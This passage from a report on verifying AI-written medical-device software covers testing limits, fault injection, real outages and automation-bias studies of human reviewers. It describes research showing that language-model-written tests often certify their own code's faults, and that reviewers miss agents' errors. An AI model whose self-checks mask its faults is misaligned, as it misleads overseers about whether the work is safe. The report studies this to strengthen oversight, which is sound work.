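Littlewood and Strigini also wrote about these limits in 1993, concluding, according to Daniels and Tudor, that it is impossible to confirm that software has reached an ultra-high level of dependability expressed as a number. Ladkin and Littlewood, drawing on both 1993 papers, add that assessors usually also need to know how the software works internally, and that this knowledge is rarely enough by itself either. They all argue that confidence in a one-in-a-billion failure rate has to rest on something besides testing, which in aviation is largely control over how engineers develop the software. None of them claims that such software must be unsafe.

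Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for functions that receive few inputs and that a computer can test much faster than people use them. The pump's dose calculation may be such a function. If the company wanted fewer than one wrong dose in 10 million calculations, it would need 30 million clean tests, which would take about five weeks at ten a second. But this works only if an automatic test oracle checks the 30 million answers.

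### Getting more from the evidence

The 3/*p* rule assumes no prior knowledge of the software, but some is usually available. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how to combine partial knowledge with test results without overstating it. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as the probability that the failure rate lies below some value. The method then considers every set of more detailed beliefs consistent with these and reports the most pessimistic prediction.

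Suppose that, after analyzing the code, an assessor is 50% sure that the failure rate is practically zero and makes no claim about what it is otherwise. The software then handles 4,602 demands without failing. By their formula, the chance that it handles another 4,602 without failing is at least 83%, compared with 50% from testing alone under the neutral starting assumption. If she had been 90% sure, the chance would be at least 97%.

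The 50% is hard to justify. Salako and Muhammad mention several kinds of evidence that could support it, including long successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process, including the team's expertise. When an AI agent writes the code, the evidence about the development process needs a substitute. A company could record how many of the agent's earlier changes proved faulty, but the record would lose much of its value whenever the supplier replaced the model. Salako and Muhammad also warn that results of this kind can shift significantly if tests are even slightly correlated.

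An older version of the product can also provide evidence. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies how the failure history of one system can support claims about its successor. According to the summary in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the approach supports such claims when there is evidence that the new system is "no worse than" the old one. The pump company would like to make this argument for an AI rewrite of code that has worked for years, but it can't assume that the rewrite is no worse. The Ivenix update that fixed the frozen screen also caused some pumps to assess their batteries incorrectly.

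For small pieces of software, testing every possible input gives a more complete answer. Ashmore, at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a test environment that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, using a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, a 32-core computer could test all 2<sup>27</sup> (about 134 million) combinations of three 8-bit integers and three 1-bit flags in under four hours. There would then be no failure rate to estimate for those inputs, provided that the oracle is right and the test hardware behaves like the real device.

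Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. Adding one 8-bit integer multiplies the work by 256 and lengthens the run to 39 days, and adding a second lengthens it to 27 years. The oracle, an executable version of a formal specification, takes most of this time. Without it, the software ran about a million cases per second per core. Ashmore also suggests exhaustively testing only the inputs that require a safety function to act. For the pump, that might mean testing every combination of sensor readings that should set off the blocked-tubing alarm.

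Exhaustive testing covers only the inputs that the tester thought to list. The Ivenix pump froze on 0010 under certain conditions. A tester who tried every number from 0 to 9,999 would have missed this, because they would have typed 10 instead of 0010. A computer could try all 11,110 sequences of one to four digits against the drug limits, with both buttons, but somebody first has to realise that the inputs to test are the digits the nurse types rather than the numbers they represent.

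## How rarely triggered faults get through testing

The leading zeros escaped because nobody would have thought to test them. Faults also get past tests that reach them. To catch a fault, a test must make the program go wrong, and the test oracle must then mark the result as wrong. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured these two steps separately, as triggering and detection, in code written by language models.

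The researchers collected 73,785 faulty programs and excluded 43,272 whose faults almost any test would reveal. From the rest, they kept the hardest fault for each task, 6,066 in all. Test suites also written by models triggered 32% to 39% of these faults on average, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1% to 2%. In nearly all cases where a test made the program give a wrong answer, the test listed that answer as correct.

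### Tests that repeat the design's mistake

Suppose the pump's specification leaves out what happens to an interrupted loading dose, and the agent assumes that a restart begins the dose again. A patient who has had 7 mL of a 10 mL dose then gets another 10 mL. If the same agent writes the tests, they will probably check for 10 mL after a restart, and the code will pass. Human programmers who test their own code make this mistake too, but the problem is worse with an agent because the code it has just written is part of the text it generates the tests from.

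In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), five models wrote tests for faulty programs. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone detected 25%. The advantage held even with vaguer descriptions. Models that saw the code did no better when told to reason step by step or to check their own tests. With the self-checking instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still found fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

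In both set-ups the tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average, so a manager cannot tell from a high coverage figure which kind of test she has. The percentages may not carry over to pump software, because the programs were short exercises and the researchers kept only faults that at most half of the reference tests exposed.

Some test-writing tools make the problem worse because they are designed to produce regression tests, which record how a program behaves now and fail if a later change alters that behaviour. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found, in 24 Java projects, that oracles from language models mainly capture what a program does, whether or not the developer wanted it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured the consequences in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They planted small faults in 145 past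 changes to three open-source projects, kept the faults that each project's own tests missed, and had a model write tests for the faulty code.

Between 8% and 17% of the new tests passed only if the fault was present, while 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. Existing tools would have discarded the tests that exposed a fault, because they keep only tests that pass on the current code. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that required a fault to pass still required it. Anyone who repairs such a fault sees a test fail and may conclude that the repair is wrong.

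A manager can insist that the agent write its tests from the specification, in a separate session, before any code exists. She can also forbid it to delete or change a failing test until someone who knows the field has looked at it. These rules help, but tests written from the description alone still missed three-quarters of the faults, and the agent can misread an ambiguous sentence the same way in both sessions.

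### Conditions missing from the test set

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies, cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found most bugs in AI-generated code easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases. An agent that leaves an edge case out of the code can easily leave it out of the tests too.

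Testers look for such cases with boundary tests, which try values at and around the limits of what a program accepts. If the drug library caps a rate at 50 mL per hour, a tester tries 49.9, 50 and 50.1, because programmers often write "less than" where they need "at most". Anyone can list the limits in the specification, but other limits exist only in the code, such as the 16-bit counter in Daniels and Tudor's example. A tester who has not read the code has no reason to try the 65,536th operation.

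Fuzzing does not need a list. A program called a fuzzer feeds the software many random or slightly altered inputs and records every crash or freeze. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches and keep altering the inputs that reach new parts. Suppose a drug on the Ivenix pump has a limit of 5 mL per hour. About 1 in 100 random four-digit entries are two zeros followed by a number from 10 to 99, so a fuzzer that presses the keys would probably freeze the pump within a few hundred entries. A fuzzer that bypasses the keypad and passes numbers straight to the dose calculation would never find the fault.

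A wrong dose does not crash the software, so fuzzing alone will miss it. Property-based testing adds a rule that must hold for every input, such as "the pump never delivers more than the programmed dose". The tool then generates inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule, so nobody has to work out the right answer for each test.

Random testing suits faults like the one in the Medfusion pump, which was triggered when someone started a bolus, interrupted it, primed the pump and restarted. A tool that chooses at random among 20 actions needs about 5,000 runs of 100 actions each for a 95% chance of hitting those four in a row. A person would not do that by hand, but a computer with a simulated pump might manage it overnight. Most such tools also cut a failing run down to the shortest sequence that still fails, which even a manager who does not program can read.

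The search can find only faults that break the rule it checks. The Medfusion pumps could also deliver too little, and a search that checked only for delivering too much would have missed that.

### Interactions between settings

Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations. If a fault depends on only two of them, testers don't need all 1,024, because each test covers 45 pairs at once. Combinatorial testing uses this to choose a small set of tests. With settings A to J, six are enough to cover every pair in all four of its states:

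| Test | Settings switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

For example, A and B are both off in test 1 and both on in test 2, only A is on in test 4, and only B is on in test 5. Any other two letters also go through all four combinations.

The six tests cannot reliably catch a fault that depends on more than two settings. Any five settings have 32 combinations, and each test covers one, so the six tests cover at most 6 of them. A fault that needs one particular combination of five will therefore usually get through, even though the testers can truthfully report that they covered every pair.

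How much this matters depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger real faults. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that about 97% of the failures in their medical device data involved no more than two conditions, while some failures in other kinds of software involved as many as six. That makes pairwise tests efficient for a pump, but the Ivenix freeze took three conditions. Twelve tests would cover every combination of three among ten on/off settings, so the extra protection takes little additional testing.

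However, real settings are rarely on/off. A tester has to reduce an infusion rate to a few values, such as low, medium and high, so the tests no longer cover faults that depend on how the nurse types the number. The method also does not account for the order or timing of events.

### Timing and load

Two large outages show how a fault can stay hidden until certain timing or load triggers it. Neither company attributed its outage to AI-written code. Both had experienced engineers and far more testing capacity than a pump maker.

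In October 2025, a fault in the automation behind DynamoDB, a database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), cut customers off from the service in its Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of two processes got there first. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program called the Planner, which regularly produces a new plan for the service's internet addresses, and three identical programs called Enactors, which install the plans independently of each other. With invented plan numbers, the events ran like this:

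1. One Enactor picked up plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in use, and began to install it. Unusual delays then held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor quickly installed plan 110 everywhere and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just installed.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the region's main address and wrote plan 100 over plan 110. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the result was out of date.
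4. The clean-up deleted plan 100 because it was so old. This removed every address for the service in that region.
5. The deletion also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could install another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Each program did what its designers intended, and a test of one Enactor alone would have passed. Testing two together is hard because their steps can interleave in many ways (184,756 if each takes ten steps), and this failure also required a long delay between the check and the write.

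The recovery exposed a different kind of weakness. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect, there were so many servers that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. It has since said it will add tests of this recovery process to its existing tests at scale.

Microsoft's outage began on 12 November 2026 and left many people without email for almost 24 hours. Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026) reproduces executive vice-president Charles Lamanna's summary of the preliminary findings. In July, Microsoft had started to install a fix on its gateway servers, which pass users' connections on to services such as Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook. The fix contained a fault that caused lock contention under certain loads. Lock contention happens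 when many tasks queue for the same shared resource and work stalls while they wait (iTnews, *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*).

The contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines and used a different mix of traffic. Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks, and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without a visible problem.

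In November, three conditions coincided. An unrelated problem had taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service, which was harmless by itself. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, moved its traffic onto the same gateway in a routine failover. Load then peaked during the US working day. Servers began to lock up, and the traffic management system sent their connections to healthy servers, which made those more likely to lock up too. The fault spread across the fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

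By the 3/*p* rule, three months of failure-free use worldwide would support a very low failure rate, but only for the traffic of those months. The failover changed the operational profile overnight. The fault's age also slowed the repair, because Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, the final report ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

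Testers search for failures of this kind with fault injection. They deliberately disturb a running system by delaying a message, shutting down a server or removing capacity, then check whether the rest keeps working. A test that paused one Enactor after its check, while another installed newer plans and cleaned up, would have exposed the DynamoDB fault. The equivalent test at Microsoft would have removed servers at peak load on the newest machines, with Teams and email traffic combined. A tester can unplug the pump during a dose or delay the motor's reply to a command.

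These tests were harder to devise before both companies explained what went wrong. Someone had to choose which component to disturb, when and for how long, and the laboratory equipment had to resemble the equipment in use. Testers can randomize the delays, but a short pause would not have let the Planner get many plans ahead. Companies therefore also limit the damage from faults they fail to find. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* reports that Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and to change how Teams traffic responds to a failure.

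### Requirements nobody wrote down

Every method so far compares the product with an expectation, but for some failures nobody has written that expectation down. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, gives the example of an agent that makes a program retry a payment if the first attempt gets no answer, but leaves out the identifier that would let the payment service recognise a repeat. If the first attempt went through, the customer pays twice. The test for the retry still passes because it checks only that the program tries again. Nobody wrote down that each customer should be charged only once, because it was too obvious.

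No tool can search a specification for what it leaves out, although an AI system can suggest possible omissions. Much of the work of finding them is asking people who know where the product will be used what must never happen, before they read the specification and start thinking in its terms. A nurse might answer that a pump must never go silent while a patient is off the ward. The testers can turn that into a rule for property-based tests, or unplug the pump and check how long the alarm lasts and how far away they can hear it.

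Hall suggests that every change come with answers to a few plain questions. One is what happens when something the program depends on is slow or unavailable, or returns an unexpected result. A manager can ask this without reading any code, and a vague answer is a reason to send the work back.

People mostly name hazards they have met or heard of, so they miss more in a new kind of product. A limited first release can reveal some of the missed hazards, since real users do things nobody planned for. Microsoft released its July fix in stages, but this revealed nothing because the dangerous conditions had not yet occurred.

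### Subgroups hidden inside a good average

A product can also pass because its testers average results across groups they should have scored separately. Suppose a program is right for 98% of 900 ordinary patients and 68% of 100 unusual ones. Its overall score is 95%, which looks fine unless someone separates the two groups.

The best-known example concerns AI built into the finished product. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues studied a model that looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2020). Its score was the chance that it would rank a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 overall and 0.94 among patients with a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Among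 patients without a drain, who were untreated and most needed a diagnosis, it scored 0.77.

The labels recorded only whether a patient had a pneumothorax, so no calculation on them could have revealed the gap. A radiologist had to realise that the drain mattered and then label which images showed one. Later work suggests that only the first step needs an expert. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), Damgaard and colleagues had non-experts mark about 3,500 chest drains. Agreement between their labels and those of experts ranged from moderate to almost perfect.

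Ordinary software needs subgroup analysis too. An AI-written dose calculation may be accurate on average and still wrong for newborns, whose doses are tiny. Testers can sort the results by patient weight, drug and infusion rate and look at the worst subgroup instead of the mean. But small subgroups limit what they can conclude. If a subgroup contains 30 cases and the program gets all of them right, the 3/*p* rule supports only the claim that the error rate in that subgroup is below 10%. And if testers compare 20 subgroups using the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about one false alarm even when nothing is wrong.

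### Which searches a non-expert can run

The pump manager can search for a failure herself if anyone would recognise it. She doesn't need to know pharmacology to see that the screen has frozen, the pump has switched off or the alarm is silent. She can leave a fuzzer pressing keys overnight, run a generated set of setting combinations, try the limits in the specification and pull the plug during a dose. An AI agent can set up the tools for her, but she should watch at least one run on the real pump because the agent might have connected the fuzzer to the wrong place, such as behind the keypad.

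A non-expert supervisor needs an expert's help before testing starts if the program can fail by giving a believable answer. Before any tool can look for violations, a pharmacist has to decide whether an interrupted dose should resume. For timing faults, an engineer who knows which parts of the software run at the same time has to say where a delay would be dangerous. For faults that affect only some patients, a clinician has to say which groups might differ. Each of these judgements may take an expert only an hour or so, and other people or a computer can then do most of the searching. If the company skips these judgements, running the tests for longer will not make up for it.

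The manager can also check whether the testing finds faults. She asks a programmer to plant 20 in a copy of the code, without telling whoever runs the tests, and counts how many they report. The share they miss gives a rough miss rate, but it is probably too low, because Hamidi and colleagues found that the usual kind of artificial faults poorly represent the mistakes that language models make. Faults from the agent's own rejected changes would be a better choice, so the company has good reason to keep those changes.

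## How expertise changes the detection of machine errors

Experience helps people resist a machine's mistakes, so the pump company's most experienced person is the obvious choice to review the agent's code after testing. But even very experienced reviewers miss many of these mistakes, and in some experiments experience made no measurable difference.

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine's suggestion, leads to errors of commission, such as approving a bad change because the agent recommended it, and errors of omission, such as never checking a low-battery alarm because the agent's summary didn't mention it. People also make the opposite mistake and reject an algorithm's output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

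Much of the evidence that compares reviewers by experience comes from radiology. In these experiments, reviewers get advice on one patient at a time from AI in a finished product, whereas the pump's reviewer judges a design before anyone uses it. But they face a similar decision about whether to go along with a machine that is usually right.

### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

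| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience made almost no difference when the supposed AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 mammograms, so an inexperienced radiologist who copied every suggestion without looking at the images would have scored higher than the inexperienced group's average. The very experienced radiologists scored only about one percentage point higher than the suggestions.

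In a smaller experiment with a commercial AI product, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*). Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

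Three readers at each level of experience rated ten false alarms, giving 30 ratings per level. The inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the marked spot in 19 of their 30 ratings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced. With the AI, the inexperienced readers also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms, up from 9 without it.

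The inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead, but they also needed the AI's help the most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the same product, while the very experienced readers improved from 94% to 97%.

Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms, because the AI had found every aneurysm in the chosen scans. Many of their readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss nothing, and worried little about what it might overlook. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The median reader normally caught 71% of cancers but only 39% of the ones the AI had missed, and readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This is the more worrying result for the pump, because its dangerous fault is likely to be one nobody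 has pointed out.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants gave their own answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations in this study.

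When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students (from 59.0% to 49.4%) and by about half as much, 4.3 points, among radiographers (from 68.6% to 64.3%). When it was right, both groups improved by similar amounts, 13.0 and 14.7 points. Students also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the diagnosis, in 32.7% of cases compared with 19.3% for radiographers.

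### Why experience predicts so little on average

The largest experiment seems to contradict these results. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), by Yu, Moehring and colleagues, analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a real AI system. The radiologists estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely each of 15 findings was, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the truth. The AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in the chest, nor having used AI tools before predicted whom it helped. Radiologists who did poorly alone did not reliably gain more from the AI either.

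Yu and colleagues also showed that using the same unaided cases to rate radiologists' skill and to measure their improvement with AI can make weak readers appear to gain the most, even when they don't. A radiologist who has bad luck on those cases looks less skilled than she is, and when she returns to her usual level with the AI, the AI seems to have helped her. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same cases for both measurements, they found a strong relationship between low skill and improvement. When they used separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

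That mistake does not account for every earlier result, since many studies group readers by training rather than by score. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, found that less experienced readers, including trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists, generally gained the most. Everyone in Yu's experiment, by contrast, was a radiologist. The gap between a trainee and a specialist may matter more than the gap between five and fifteen years in the job. But the comparisons are weak. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, another review, found the same tendency, but in studies where an experience group often consisted of one person. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 review of lung scans, did not compare junior and senior readers because the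 studies defined "junior" differently.

The two studies also measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the machine was wrong, whereas Yu and colleagues asked who benefits across all cases, in most of which the AI was nearly right. A reviewer who rejects some good advice and some bad advice can have the same average performance as one who follows all of it.

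*AI Knows Best?* (2025) shows this trade-off outside medicine. It compared experienced tutors with lay people on tutoring decisions, with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. The lay people followed the AI more often and were more accurate overall, but they also followed it more often when it was wrong. The tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. A company that picked reviewers by overall accuracy would have picked the lay people, which would be a poor choice if one wrong approval could kill a patient.

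Yu and colleagues separated the cases by the size of the AI's error. Radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 points on average when the AI was within 20 points of the truth, but got worse by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. That decline is large, since a radiologist's average error without the AI was between about 6 and 14 points. Such large AI errors were rare (371 readings, against 176,130 in the first group), so this is the radiology result closest to the rare failure that worries the pump manager. However, the researchers did not break this result down by the radiologists' experience. They also caution that cases on which the AI fails badly may differ in other ways, so the AI's advice may not account for the whole effect.

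### Programmers who judge AI-made code

Programmers do not seem much better protected against machine errors. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave short functions to 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each function came with an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result is right. Language models had written the assertions, and half were wrong.

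The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about what they would have got by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or not, so a manager would learn very little by asking how sure they were.

In the worst case, a function had to list the numbers that two lists share, each number once. The assertion did not remove repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, but the assertion required 1, 1 and would have rejected correct code. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the mistake, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. Trying one list with a repeated number would have exposed the mistake.

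Neither years of experience, nor skill in Python, nor practice in writing assertions predicted who did well in the experiment, though this result was exploratory. The functions were short and self-contained, so finding a fault required careful logic but no memory of how similar systems had failed, and experienced engineers had little chance to use what they knew. Experience might matter more in 100,000 lines of pump software. Still, the experiment suggests that a job title is weak evidence that someone will catch a subtle logical mistake.

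Effort seems to have mattered more. Programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97. In a follow-up, ten developers explained their thinking aloud. Those who called an assertion wrong had usually worked through an example that broke it, often to confirm a suspicion. Developers who relied partly on a feeling that an assertion looked right or wrong were mistaken in 7 of 12 cases.

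Comments describing the assertion in plain English did not improve accuracy overall, and incomplete comments made the programmers more confident than they were with no comment. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, found a related effect among 173 programmers who tried a JavaScript problem and then received an AI-written solution. They copied more of the solution when it had comments, whatever their level of expertise. The study measured how much people copied, not whether they noticed faults. But if an agent can make its code more acceptable to experts just by adding comments, a tidy explanation should not count as evidence that the code works.

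The results on security are mixed. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 developers used an early code model, wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, and rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences with 58 people on one task, and Asare and colleagues found that an assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. These developers were writing code with an AI rather than reviewing finished work, so the results are weak evidence about who should do the reviewing.

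There is less evidence from other branches of engineering. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared documents that language models had written for a systems-engineering project with an expert's version. Text-analysis software could not tell them apart when the prompts were carefully written, but the AI versions had serious flaws that the researchers thought a reader could easily miss. The researchers did not test whether reviewers would miss these flaws.

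### Limits of the experiments

The pump company can't predict its own reviewers' miss rate from any of this. Dratsch's comparison also has a major gap. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they never measured how the radiologists performed without the AI, so some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may simply have been hard to read. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 80% to 20%, but it could explain part of it.

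The suggestions were also simulated, so the researchers decided where the mistakes fell. A real system tends to make mistakes for a reason. Kim's false alarms, for instance, came from vessel loops and other normal structures that look like aneurysms. Reviewers may find real mistakes harder to catch than simulated ones because the same features mislead people and machines. But experts who have learned which normal structures to expect may find real mistakes easier to catch.

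Small groups weaken the more reassuring results. In Kim's experiment, false alarms caused no significant change in the ratings of the "very experienced" readers, but there were only three of them, and a single reader who was more easily misled could have changed the result. In Rainey's experiment, the difference in accuracy between students and radiographers was not statistically significant, and the figure for radiographers given wrong advice came from 39 final decisions. Many participants also read the X-rays on a phone, which hospitals would not allow. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical literature and concluded that relying on AI can impair doctors' performance, but that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

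The most serious limit of these studies for this report is that the machine was wrong so often. It gave bad advice on 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set, 43% of Rainey's examinations and half of Kim's scans, and half of Kaufman's assertions were wrong. Researchers have a practical reason to use such high error rates. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, set the rate at 27% to get enough wrong suggestions to study without making the radiologists distrust all of them. If one suggestion in 200 were wrong, each reader would have to judge 2,400 cases to meet 12 errors. At ten changes a week, the pump manager would need more than four and a half years to review that many.

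If Dratsch's percentages held at that rate, 1,000 suggestions would include five wrong ones. An inexperienced reader would get about four of those wrong, and a very experienced one between two and three. Replacing the novice with the expert would hardly change overall accuracy, but it would prevent about a third of these errors. However, there is no good reason to think the percentages would hold, because people pay less attention when errors are rare. After seeing 199 good changes, an expert may review the next one much as a novice would.

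The experiments also provide little evidence about the pump manager, because even the least experienced people in the radiology studies were residents and students with some training in reading images. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) studied marketing staff who had to judge an AI's data analysis, which is closer to her position.

### What experience supplies

Experience provides several things that a company can partly get in other ways. One is an independent opinion, because a specialist can judge a scan before seeing the machine's output. Kim's inexperienced readers could often judge scans on their own too. Most of the ratings that the AI led them to raise were for arteries that the same reader, without the AI, had correctly and confidently called normal. But their instructions were to look at the AI's marks first.

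It therefore matters whether people try a problem before or after seeing the machine's answer. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists relied more on detection software when it showed its marks from the start than when it showed them after an unaided reading. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to work on the problem before seeing the AI's answer, though this took more effort. While Li and colleagues were preparing their study, many people who could see the AI's solution straight away copied it without fully understanding the question, so the final version made everyone try the problem first.

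Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect people from its errors. Rainey's students committed to an answer first and still gave up correct answers when the AI's differed. They probably had less reason to trust their own reading.

Forming an independent opinion is harder for code than for a scan. A radiologist has the patient's image, which exists independently of the AI. The pump's reviewer has only the specification and the agent's code, and once he starts reading the code he tends to think in its terms. Before reading it, he could write down what the pump should do when a nurse interrupts a loading dose, refills the tubing and restarts. That takes much less time than writing the program, but it requires some knowledge of infusions. A student in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) let the AI write only code that the student could judge, a stricter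 rule that non-expert supervisors, almost by definition, can't follow.

Experience also helps reviewers notice what is missing. They can see a wrong line on the screen, but to spot a missing safeguard they must already know that it should be there. This is difficult even for experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the assessments. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something that was.

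AI help can make novices worse at spotting possible faults. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices inspected written requirements for "smells", signs that a requirement may be faulty. They identified the smells less accurately with a language model's support. Those who did their first inspection with the model also improved less with practice. The experiment had no expert group for comparison, but it suggests that junior reviewers who use AI from their first day may become experts more slowly.

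Experts can lose skill too. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After AI became a routine part of their work, the share of examinations done without AI in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other things may have changed between the two periods, but a company that relies on a senior programmer to catch the agent's mistakes should probably make sure he still writes some code himself.

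Finally, a reviewer must be willing to overrule the machine, which depends partly on who bears the consequences of disagreeing. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they did not believe, because of the legal risk if it turned out to be real. Another said that the doctors who order the scans worry when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. At the pump company, a programmer has to explain the delay if she rejects a change but usually doesn't have to explain an approval. Seniority helps even if the senior person knows no more about the code, because colleagues are less likely to challenge her.

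Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. Kim's study of radiologists shows that this effect depends on what people expect to be held accountable for. If a company blames reviewers only for ignoring the AI, accountability will make them follow it more closely. Teaching reviewers about AI is not enough either. Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had trained in how such systems work.

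Reviewers can also be too willing to overrule a machine. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access would have done better to trust it more. For the pump, though, rejecting a good change delays the work by a few days, while approving a bad one may harm a patient, so the company can accept a reviewer who is too suspicious.

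Since years in the job predict so little, Yu and colleagues suggest measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI on realistic cases before deciding who should use it. The pump company can measure its reviewers the same way with the planted faults it uses to check its testing, as long as some of the faults are omissions and the code comes with the agent's usual confident summary. It needs enough faults to separate skill from luck. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 51% to 91%.

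## Checks that a non-expert can carry out

The pump's project manager would probably miss most of the planted faults if the company gave her the agent's work and asked only what was wrong with it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu put ten marketing and sales professionals in a similar position. The participants knew their field and used marketing data at work, but none had worked as a programmer or data scientist.

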